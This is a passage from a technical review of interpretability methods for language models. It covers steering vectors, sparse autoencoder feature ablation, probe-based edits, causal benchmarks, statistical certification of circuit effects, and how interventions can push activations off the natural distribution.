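A researcher who tested only α = 5 and looked only at "happy" would conclude that the vector makes happy words less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found such rises and falls in real language models. Across eleven models, the share of answers expressing the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Prediction loss on ordinary text rose with α² at first, as their theory predicts, and levelled off once the output no longer depended on the text.

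A dose-response curve is better evidence that the network uses a feature when it covers the values that v·h takes on real inputs. Suppose v has length 1, and v·h averages +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If adding about 2v to h changes "is" to "are", the natural difference between singular and plural subjects is large enough to affect the verb. If the change takes 20v, we learn little about how the network handles real sentences. A smooth curve alone is not enough, since increasing the dormant unit h₅ also raises the output in a straight line.

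Some steering vectors have no useful range of strengths. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, and stronger steering produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user and did not replace it with another behaviour. Probe quality did not predict these outcomes. The risk vector failed even though its probe explained more of the variance in its trait (79.5%) than the probe for the deference vector, which worked (73.7%).

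### Lowering a feature where it is active

The reverse test takes inputs on which a sparse autoencoder feature is naturally active and removes its contribution:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Subtracting a feature's contribution from the activation h changes h in proportion to how active the feature is, so an inactive feature cannot produce an effect. It also keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which replacing h with an edited reconstruction would remove.

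In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on features that respond to a single word or symbol. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the logit of its own token. In 178 of 208 layers, across five language models and several sets of autoencoders, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength. Removing features for numbers and digits had the largest effect among the main categories, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

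A feature for "7" is active at the position of the 7, where the logits are for the *next* token. Measuring those logits therefore shows that the feature makes another 7 more likely, but not that the model uses the digit in a task such as arithmetic.

The result also depended on the autoencoder. With one published set for Llama models, the token's rank, as read from the edited layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features. With another set, for Gemma-2 models, the figure was only 62–71%. The language models differed too, but Cho and colleagues found differences even between autoencoders trained on the same model. A small effect may therefore mean that the autoencoder divides the property among several features.

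### Two features for green

Features that look alike can have quite different effects. Anthropic researchers describe an example in a set of preliminary notes: Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features were active on the same token of the prompt. Both responded to text about green, and both directly promoted words for green. (They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the outputs of feed-forward layers.)

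| Feature inhibited | "What is the color of grass?" | "What is the hex value of green?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Green | 00FF00 |
| A | Green | 0000FF (blue) |
| B | Red | not reported |

Inhibiting A changed the answer about the hex code (the six-character code for a colour on a web page) but not the answer about grass. The model therefore seems to rely on A only for the hex code question, even though A is active for both.

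The researchers had predicted the difference from the later features that A and B connect to, weighting each connection by how often the connected features are active together. A mostly connected to features for writing hex codes, and B to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". They then tested this approach on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 means it always put the right feature first and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also given the later connections, a modest improvement on a small test.

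In these ten groups, inhibiting a feature meant multiplying its coefficient by a negative number, which does more than remove the feature. A factor of −1, for instance, subtracts the feature's contribution twice and gives the coefficient a value it never has on real inputs. Setting the coefficient to zero would test more cleanly whether the network uses the feature.

### Features the probe finds and features that drive the answer

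In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues used removal to test which parts of a probe's direction the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly to factual statements. A probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. With w for the probe's weights and M for logit(True) − logit(False), the scores were

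probe alignment = |w·dᵢ|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, although chance would give about 2. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The next table gives averages over five repetitions, with 16 features in each set.

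| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing a feature subtracts only what it naturally contributes, so removing an inactive feature has no effect even if its gradient is large. This can explain why removing the features with the highest gradients did so little. The most effective set in the table came from a method that used both how active each feature was and its alignment with the probe.

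Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the two rankings works because it selects features that are both active and aligned, but this is doubtful because neither ranking measures activity. The sign of each feature's effect may matter more. The gradient ranking doesn't distinguish features that push the output towards "True" from those that push it towards "False", so the effects of its top features can cancel. Features that also align with the probe are more likely to push in the same direction.

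The main comparison held when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of "True" answers changed, compared with only 4% of "False" ones. Some of the removed features may encode a bias towards the word "True" rather than information about the statement. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

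### Matching directions that are never active

A removal test can also miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Autoencoder coefficients cannot be negative, so a feature pointing in the plural direction is active only for plural subjects. Removing it from a singular sentence does nothing because its coefficient is already 0, even though the network uses the coordinate for singular subjects too. Subtracting the feature's direction from a plural sentence, however, can make the verb singular.

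In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied a small network whose true features were known. The network had to compress 32 features into 8 numbers, and it kept 22 of the features. For each of those 22, a well-trained sparse autoencoder found a direction whose cosine with the feature's own direction was at least 0.90, ignoring sign. For two of them, the cosine was above 0.999, but the matching direction was never active when the feature was present. Each of these two features pointed almost exactly opposite to another feature, and the matching direction was active only for that other feature.

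Setting the matched direction's coefficient to zero had no effect at all on these two features. Adding the direction with a negative sign raised the correct output 310 times as much as the average other output for one feature and 203 times as much for the other, so the lack of effect from zeroing does not mean that the network ignores the features. Projecting out the whole axis would have removed them.

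In a poorly trained autoencoder, 3 of 18 matched directions were never active. Bal also reports a figure of 77%, but it comes from an earlier run and counts every best match, including many with cosines below 0.90. In GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts matched a direction at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matches was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but checking whether a feature is active takes almost no computation and should come before any removal test.

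### Why steering varies between prompts

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The vectors often had the intended effect on average, but they had no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. They were more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along v.

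Sentiment gives an example of how this can happen. Let s be +1 after a word of praise and −1 after a word of criticism, let n be −1 if "not" comes before that word and +1 otherwise, and suppose the network rates a review by s·n. Subtracting s for an unfavourable review from s for a favourable one gives +2 if neither review contains "not" and −2 if both do. If 20% of pairs contain "not", the average difference, v, is 1.2, and the average cosine between the individual differences and v is 0.6. Adding v then raises the rating of the 80% of reviews without "not" and lowers the rest, although the network uses s in all of them.

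Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six models and 38 datasets. Their best one was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance with the property + total variance without it)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the logit difference changed with α. That leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. Some steering failures may therefore come from a badly estimated vector, although the evidence from real models is only correlational.

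*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this, as it found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. But it measured separation by the size of the difference between activations, and a large difference may still be small compared with the spread within each class. It also scored how strongly steered answers expressed a trait, not how much steering had changed them, so a trait the model already showed could score well.

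Even a well-estimated vector can have unpredictable effects if concepts overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between a prompt's current activation and one that would express the target concept, and calls the direction of this difference the axis. A general steering vector usually points partly along this axis and partly sideways, and the sideways part can either help the target concept or strengthen competing ones. We can measure the size of the sideways part, but its effect depends on which concepts make up the difference. In two dimensions, for example, the difference (1, 1) could come from one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or from a single concept along (1, 1). The difference is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart using the activations alone. Experiments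 with 100 concepts supported the expectation that overall trends are easier to predict than the result for a particular prompt.

Some features have no consistent effect that could be used for steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts where they were active, and compared how the logits changed. The changes from removing a given feature rarely shared one direction. Features involved in recalling a city's country often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the word to be copied differs each time. Such a feature can be necessary on every prompt but useless for steering the model toward any particular word.

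### What a failed attempt shows

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) report a clear failure of steering in *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave language models text descriptions of technical drawings and tested whether the models represented relations between shapes, such as parallel or tangent. Linear probes on eight models scored about 0.7, where guessing among the eight possible labels would give 0.125. They then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" with a difference-of-means vector. At the highest strength, 0–7% of answers changed to the target, which was no better than with random directions (0.5–8.2%). Steering a property of the whole drawing, from "under-constrained" to "well-constrained", never worked.

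The models' answers without steering partly explain this. The three models scored only 0.089 to 0.141 when asked to name the relation, which is about the level of guessing, so there was little sign that they used it for this task. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, they scored 0.637 to 0.699, but fine-tuning may have changed the representation as well as how later layers use it.

In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, restoring an original activation after corrupting the input often brought back the probe's original prediction. The experiment did not measure the model's answer, so it does not show that the model could use the relation when steering failed.

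A failed steering attempt shows that one vector, at the strengths and positions tested, did not produce the expected change. The network may not use the feature, but the vector may also be inaccurate, the push may have stayed on an activation plateau, or the effect may depend on the prompt. A vector learned from one text format may also fail in another. The failure is more informative if the researcher can show that the same answer can be changed at that layer, for instance by patching in the whole activation from an input with the target property. If patching changes the answer and steering does not, the answer depends on something in the whole activation that the vector does not provide.

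## How the methods compare on common tests

Most papers on these methods use their own task, model and measure of success, which makes their results hard to compare. A few groups have run several methods on the same test, but how the methods rank depends heavily on what the test measures.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues edited BERT's activations and checked the results with *validation probes*, trained separately from the probes used to make the edits. They tested subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The targeted property was the number of the subject ("boy"). The nuisance property, which should not affect the verb, was the number of a non-subject noun just before the gap ("keys"). They edited only the activation at the gap.

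The scores use the *total variation distance*, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let Q be a validation probe's probabilities for the targeted property after the edit. For a counterfactual edit,

completeness = 1 − TV(Q, all probability on the new value)

which is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new value. Erasure should instead leave the probe undecided between the property's k values:

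completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(Q, equal probabilities)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score 0. For the nuisance property, let P and Q be the probe's probabilities before and after the edit. Then

selectivity = 1 − TV(P, Q)/m, with m = max(1 − smallest P, largest P)

where m is the largest change possible. If an edit lowers the probe's confidence that "keys" is plural from 90% to 60%, the selectivity for that sentence is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Both scores are averaged over the test sentences and combined in a harmonic mean:

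reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. For example, leaving the activation alone gives a selectivity of 1 but a completeness near 0, and therefore a reliability near 0.

The grammatical numbers of the two nouns tend to be correlated in real text. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data, so that a probe for one noun would not rely on the other. They kept it in the data used to make the edits, because researchers usually can't remove every such correlation.

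### Results on BERT

The table shows the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
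| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on BERT's output. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time without any edit, but almost never did so after AlterRep edits at most of the strengths tested.

The gradient attacks were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 achieved the best balance found in any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent these properties nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly in its later ones.

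Linear validation probes gave the same ranking of methods at each layer. This counts against another possible explanation, that an attack that fooled the attacked probes might also fool the validation probes because both were small nonlinear networks.

### Why erasure scores poorly

INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and AlterRep scored 1.00, although both used the same classifiers here. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so an activation with number erased doesn't correspond to any real sentence. The validation probes' training data contained nothing like it. An edit from singular to plural does have a natural counterpart, the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

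The formula may also be unfair to erasure, because it requires the probe to give "singular" and "plural" equal probability on each sentence. Suppose that after erasure the probe assigns 95% probability to "singular" on half the sentences and 95% to "plural" on the rest, with no relation to the actual subjects. Its predictions carry no information about number, but the completeness is only 0.1. A counterfactual edit that makes the probe assign 95% probability to the new value scores 0.95. A fairer test would be to train new probes on the erased activations and see whether they can predict the property, as researchers usually do when testing INLP and RLACE.

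A larger drop in BERT's accuracy on verbs does not make AlterRep a better method than erasure. Perfect erasure should reduce accuracy to about 50%, while a perfect flip, which AlterRep attempts, should reduce it to about 0%.

Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable edits generally had larger effects on the verb, and took this as support for their measures. At the final layer, this relationship is partly guaranteed, because the probes may be detecting BERT's choice of verb.

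The experiment covers one small model and two properties with two values each. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 accounts only for its effect on the grammatical number of one other noun. The edit may have affected tense or topic much more or much less than that.

### The same measures on Llama 3 and Pythia

Khorasani and colleagues used these measures to test HDMI, which computes its edit from the network's own output rather than from a probe. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using the same kind of agreement sentences. Each cell gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order.

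| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94, 0.81, **0.87** | 0.93, 0.85, **0.89** |
| AlterRep | 0.95, 0.65, **0.77** | 1.00, 0.32, **0.49** |
| FGSM | 0.58, 0.33, **0.42** | 0.44, 1.00, **0.61** |
| PGD | 0.54, 0.41, **0.47** | 0.71, 0.53, **0.61** |

HDMI was about as complete as AlterRep but more selective. It did worse on some other grammatical tasks. On one that involved filling a gap in the subject position, its reliability on Llama was 0.63, while FGSM's was 0.96.

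For these other tasks, the nuisance property was the type of the most recent preposition. On one task about reflexive pronouns, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. The sentences in each task share a template, so the type of preposition probably never varied, and the probe would then have produced the same output regardless of the edit.

None of the three measures depends on the network's output. An edit to the unused unit h₂ in the two-unit network would be perfectly complete, and could be perfectly selective, without changing the verb. The measures also don't test whether real inputs ever produce an activation like the edited one. A high reliability score means that the edit changed what the probes detect in the intended way, which is useful to know before interpreting the edit's effect on the output.

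### Effects on grammar, with a control task

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured the output directly on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, they took the activation for "The author near the senators" and replaced its component along a single direction with the value from "The authors near the senators". Their score, the log odds-ratio, is how much this replacement changes the logit difference between "is" and "are". They took the score at the most effective position in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

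Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the direction to intervene on, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effects, but with enough freedom it can make a model produce arbitrary answers. They therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to test how well each method could impose an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs, and adjusted the scores for this. The table gives the results for the largest model.

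| Source of the direction | Log odds-ratio | Adjusted for the control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Top principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A score of 9.95 means that the edit typically multiplied the odds of the other verb by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the linear probe's 3.42. After the adjustment, however, the linear probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Much of DAS's advantage therefore came from its ability to change outputs in general. Arora and colleagues call the adjusted score selectivity, in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

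### Changing one attribute of a city

An edit can have a large effect and still change too much. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. To change Paris's continent, they copy the supposed continent feature from a prompt about Tokyo. "Paris is in the continent of" should then continue with "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". They calculate

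disentanglement = ½ (share of targeted answers that change correctly + share of other answers that stay the same)

On Llama2-7B, a version of DAS trained for both goals at once scored highest, with 60.1% on entities not in the training data and 65.6% on new prompts. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%, sparse autoencoder features 48.6% and 46.8%, and principal components 39.5% and 39.1%.

These scores should be compared with 50%, because an edit that does nothing changes none of the targeted answers and preserves all the others. The sparse autoencoder and the principal components both score below that. If the score were the harmonic mean of the two rates instead of their average, an edit that does nothing would score 0.

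A low score can also reflect how the model stores its knowledge. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although they could separate language from continent. If Llama uses the same directions for country and language, no edit to those directions can change one without the other. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as evidence about the model. With any selectivity score, an imperfect result may be the best possible for that network.

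### A benchmark for variables and circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines part of the city test with arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right name. One half of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, mostly using interchange accuracy. DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates.

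*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in the competition improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. The table shows average interchange accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS trained with a simple nonlinear function | 84% | 70% | 72% |
| DAS trained with an added nonlinear network | 83% | 70% | 72% |
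| Ordinary DAS | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| Selected coordinates | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Whole activation | 53% | 47% | 47% |

Doing nothing would again score about 50%, because half the prompts ask about an attribute that the edit should not change. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables that the model does not have, which Sutter and colleagues proved for sufficiently flexible maps. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, and *CausalGym*'s control task would be an obvious candidate because it erased DAS's lead.

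The new methods did not improve results on addition. The proposed variable is whether adding the units digits carries a one, as in 17 + 25. On Llama, ordinary DAS and the version with a simple nonlinear function both reached 65% at the best layer, and every method tested on the smaller Gemma model performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. A low score on the benchmark could mean either that the method missed the variable or that the model doesn't have it.

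The other half of *MIB* tests methods for finding circuits. It replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with activations from another input and calculates

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(empty circuit)) / (M(full model) − M(empty circuit))

where M is the logit difference. One score averages the distance of faithfulness from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits scored about 0.7. On the task with two names, the best gradient-based methods scored 0.04 or less on all four models.

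Patching each connection exactly was not always better than approximating its effect with a gradient. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching did worse than the simplest gradient approximation, scoring 0.49 against 0.15, where lower is better. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers used fewer examples for it, which may explain the result. Both methods also measure connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

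In the 2025 competition, the best method depended on the measure. One successful approach averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effects changed sign when the researchers resampled the data.

### Scoring explanations by control

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested whether editing a method's features can steer a model without making its text incoherent. They tried to make four language models mention topics such as coffee or yoga in response to 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared, and another language model rated the text for coherence.

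The *logit lens* and the *tuned lens* usually produced the most successful edits. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token, and the tuned lens applies a learned linear map first. To make the model mention yoga, the researchers raised the score for "yoga" and converted the scores back into an activation. These edits succeeded about 50–60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Sparse autoencoder features, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits. The probes had all classified their test data perfectly, so a probe that detects a feature accurately won't necessarily steer the model well.

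Prompting the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the edits. For broader targets, such as writing in French, no editing method worked consistently.

This test favours the lenses because they act almost directly on the score of the word the researchers count. Like HDMI, they can raise a word's probability whether or not the model was already using the corresponding feature. The success of prompting shows that controlling a model's output is different from explaining it, since a prompt can control the output without identifying any internal feature.

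### Sampling error and certified effects

All these scores are averages over a limited number of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's causal effect varies widely between inputs. Gradient approximations add noise, and small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

Searching through many components produces more false positives. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so even if none of them had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about seven on average. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for methods that correct for such searches, and notes that researchers disagree on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

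Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to put guaranteed bounds on causal scores. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, then chooses a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average of Y over those inputs and interventions. After n random tests, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is 0.03.

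That guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. One remedy is to replace δ at step n with 6δ/(π²n²). These values sum to δ over all n, so the bounds hold at all steps simultaneously. However, the margin at 2,000 tests grows to 0.07.

Asiaee gets much narrower bounds by betting against each possible average m. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and after each test multiplies it by

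1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is a stake based only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which it does, which is 20 times the starting capital for δ = 0.05. If the scores vary little, this rules out wrong values quickly.

Asiaee tested circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. Restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 97.2% of the original behaviour. The betting method needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler bounds needed 1,875. At 2,000 tests, the betting method's margin was about 0.005.

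The bounds can also show that a comparison is inconclusive. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, two ways of simplifying a layer had rates of disagreement with the original that differed by 0.033. The simpler bounds had a margin of 0.067, too wide to tell which simplification was better, but the betting bounds had a margin of 0.016, which was narrow enough.

The certified claim applies only to the stated interventions. One simplified version of the digit network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image. Agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

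The choice of score also affects the comparison. The GPT-2 experiment caps recovery at 100%, so it would hide the inflated effects that DAS often produces. Asiaee distinguishes estimating an effect from establishing that the effect measures the right thing. For example, a researcher could certify, to any desired precision, that raising the dormant unit h₅ makes the verb plural, even though the network never uses h₅.

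### The five kinds of test

The benchmarks mostly compare ways of finding and editing a chosen feature. Among eigenvector methods, they cover principal components but not eigenvectors of the Jacobian, so the table also draws on individual experiments.

| Test | Question it answers | What a positive result supports | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Does the output change without it? | The output depends on something the edit removed | The edit also damaged correlated features | Another copy survived, or later components compensated |
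| Attacking a probe | Does the output follow when the probe's prediction changes? | The output depends on something the attack changed | The attack changed other features or a dormant direction | The attack changed a copy that the network does not use |
| Perturbing along eigenvectors | Does the output respond along the directions of greatest variation or sensitivity? | The network responds to pushes along that direction | The direction is sensitive but barely varies on real inputs | The push was too small to leave an activation plateau |
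| Swapping in values from another input | Does the output follow the other input's value? | The difference between the two inputs at that location can change the output | A learned direction worked through a normally inactive path | An unpatched copy preserved the original answer |
| Adding a feature | Can a push in this direction produce the behaviour? | The direction can control the output | A strong push replaced the normal computation | The vector, layer or strength was wrong |

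## Why an effect does not prove use

A positive result in any of the five tests invites the same inference: changing this activation changed the output, so the network uses the feature. The inference rests on four assumptions that the effect itself does not test:

- The edited activation resembles ones that the network produces by itself.
- The effect came from changing the property the researcher names.
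- No rival explanation fits the results equally well.
- The result holds for inputs the researcher did not test.

### Edits leave the natural distribution

A network's *natural distribution* is the set of activations it produces on real inputs without intervention. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce activations outside this set, unless the set has a very unusual shape. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

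In general, suppose that patching a coordinate from one activation in a set into another never produces an activation outside the set. The set must then contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because we could reach any combination by patching one coordinate at a time. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Activations in which two coordinates always rise and fall together do not fill such a box, so patching one of those coordinates alone can produce an activation outside the set.

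The proof doesn't show how far typical edits move activations from natural ones, so Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods. They tested mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoder reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS in another language model with 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

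### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure v is harmless if it doesn't affect the network's later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. In the two-unit network, setting the unused unit h₂ to 50 produces an activation that no real input would, but the verb stays the same.

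Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. If an edit disturbs an intermediate layer but the disturbance cancels out before the output, it doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it could mislead a researcher making a claim about that layer.

Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. DAS can find such a pathway by searching for a large effect, as in the subspace illusion. Their example shows that a plain difference of means can activate one without any search. The circuit has four inputs and three hidden units, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

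u₁ = ReLU(0.75·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.5·h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit outputs A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
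| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference changes both B answers to A, so a researcher would count two successes. But in case 1, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations. In case 2, the change comes from u₁, which has the same value as in a natural A. But h₄, which is never active in class A, supplies a third of the weighted input to u₁, and without it u₁ would stay at 0.

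As a check, Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the *convex hull* of the natural A activations, the set of all their weighted averages. Here the hull is the line segment from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0). Case 1 projects to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the answer returns to B. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural distribution.

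That conclusion is right for case 1, but the projection doesn't establish it. The midpoint is the mean of class A, and it is the only point on the line that the circuit does not classify as A. Case 2 projects to the same midpoint, so the check also rejects the flip that went through a natural unit. A convex hull can contain mixtures that the network never produces, and an effect may disappear because of the mixture rather than a fault in the original edit. Setting u₃ to 0 is a better check because it reverses the flip in case 1 and leaves the flip in case 2 unchanged.

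An edit can also produce an unnatural activation even if each coordinate has a value that occurs on real inputs. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on all real inputs, so they cancel. The output is 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with an output of −1. This matches the second input's output, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output on real inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in trained networks.

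### Dormant behavioural changes

An edit may also have side effects that appear only in contexts the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues call these *dormant behavioural changes*. They add a third answer, C, and a context value, c, to the circuit. The scores are now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5·u₃ for A, 0.25 for B, and u₃ + c − 1 for C. A wins ties with B.

In edited case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The circuit answers A when c is 0, but C once c exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, u₃ is 0, and C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. Between those values, the edited circuit answers C, which the unedited circuit never does in that range. A researcher who ran all the tests at c = 0 would see only a switch from B to A. No one can test a language model in every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any departure that later layers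 do not ignore.

### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent departures by adding a penalty to DAS. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce. For example, after an edit from singular to plural, the target h* would be an average over plural sentences that match the original in the other relevant variables. The penalty is

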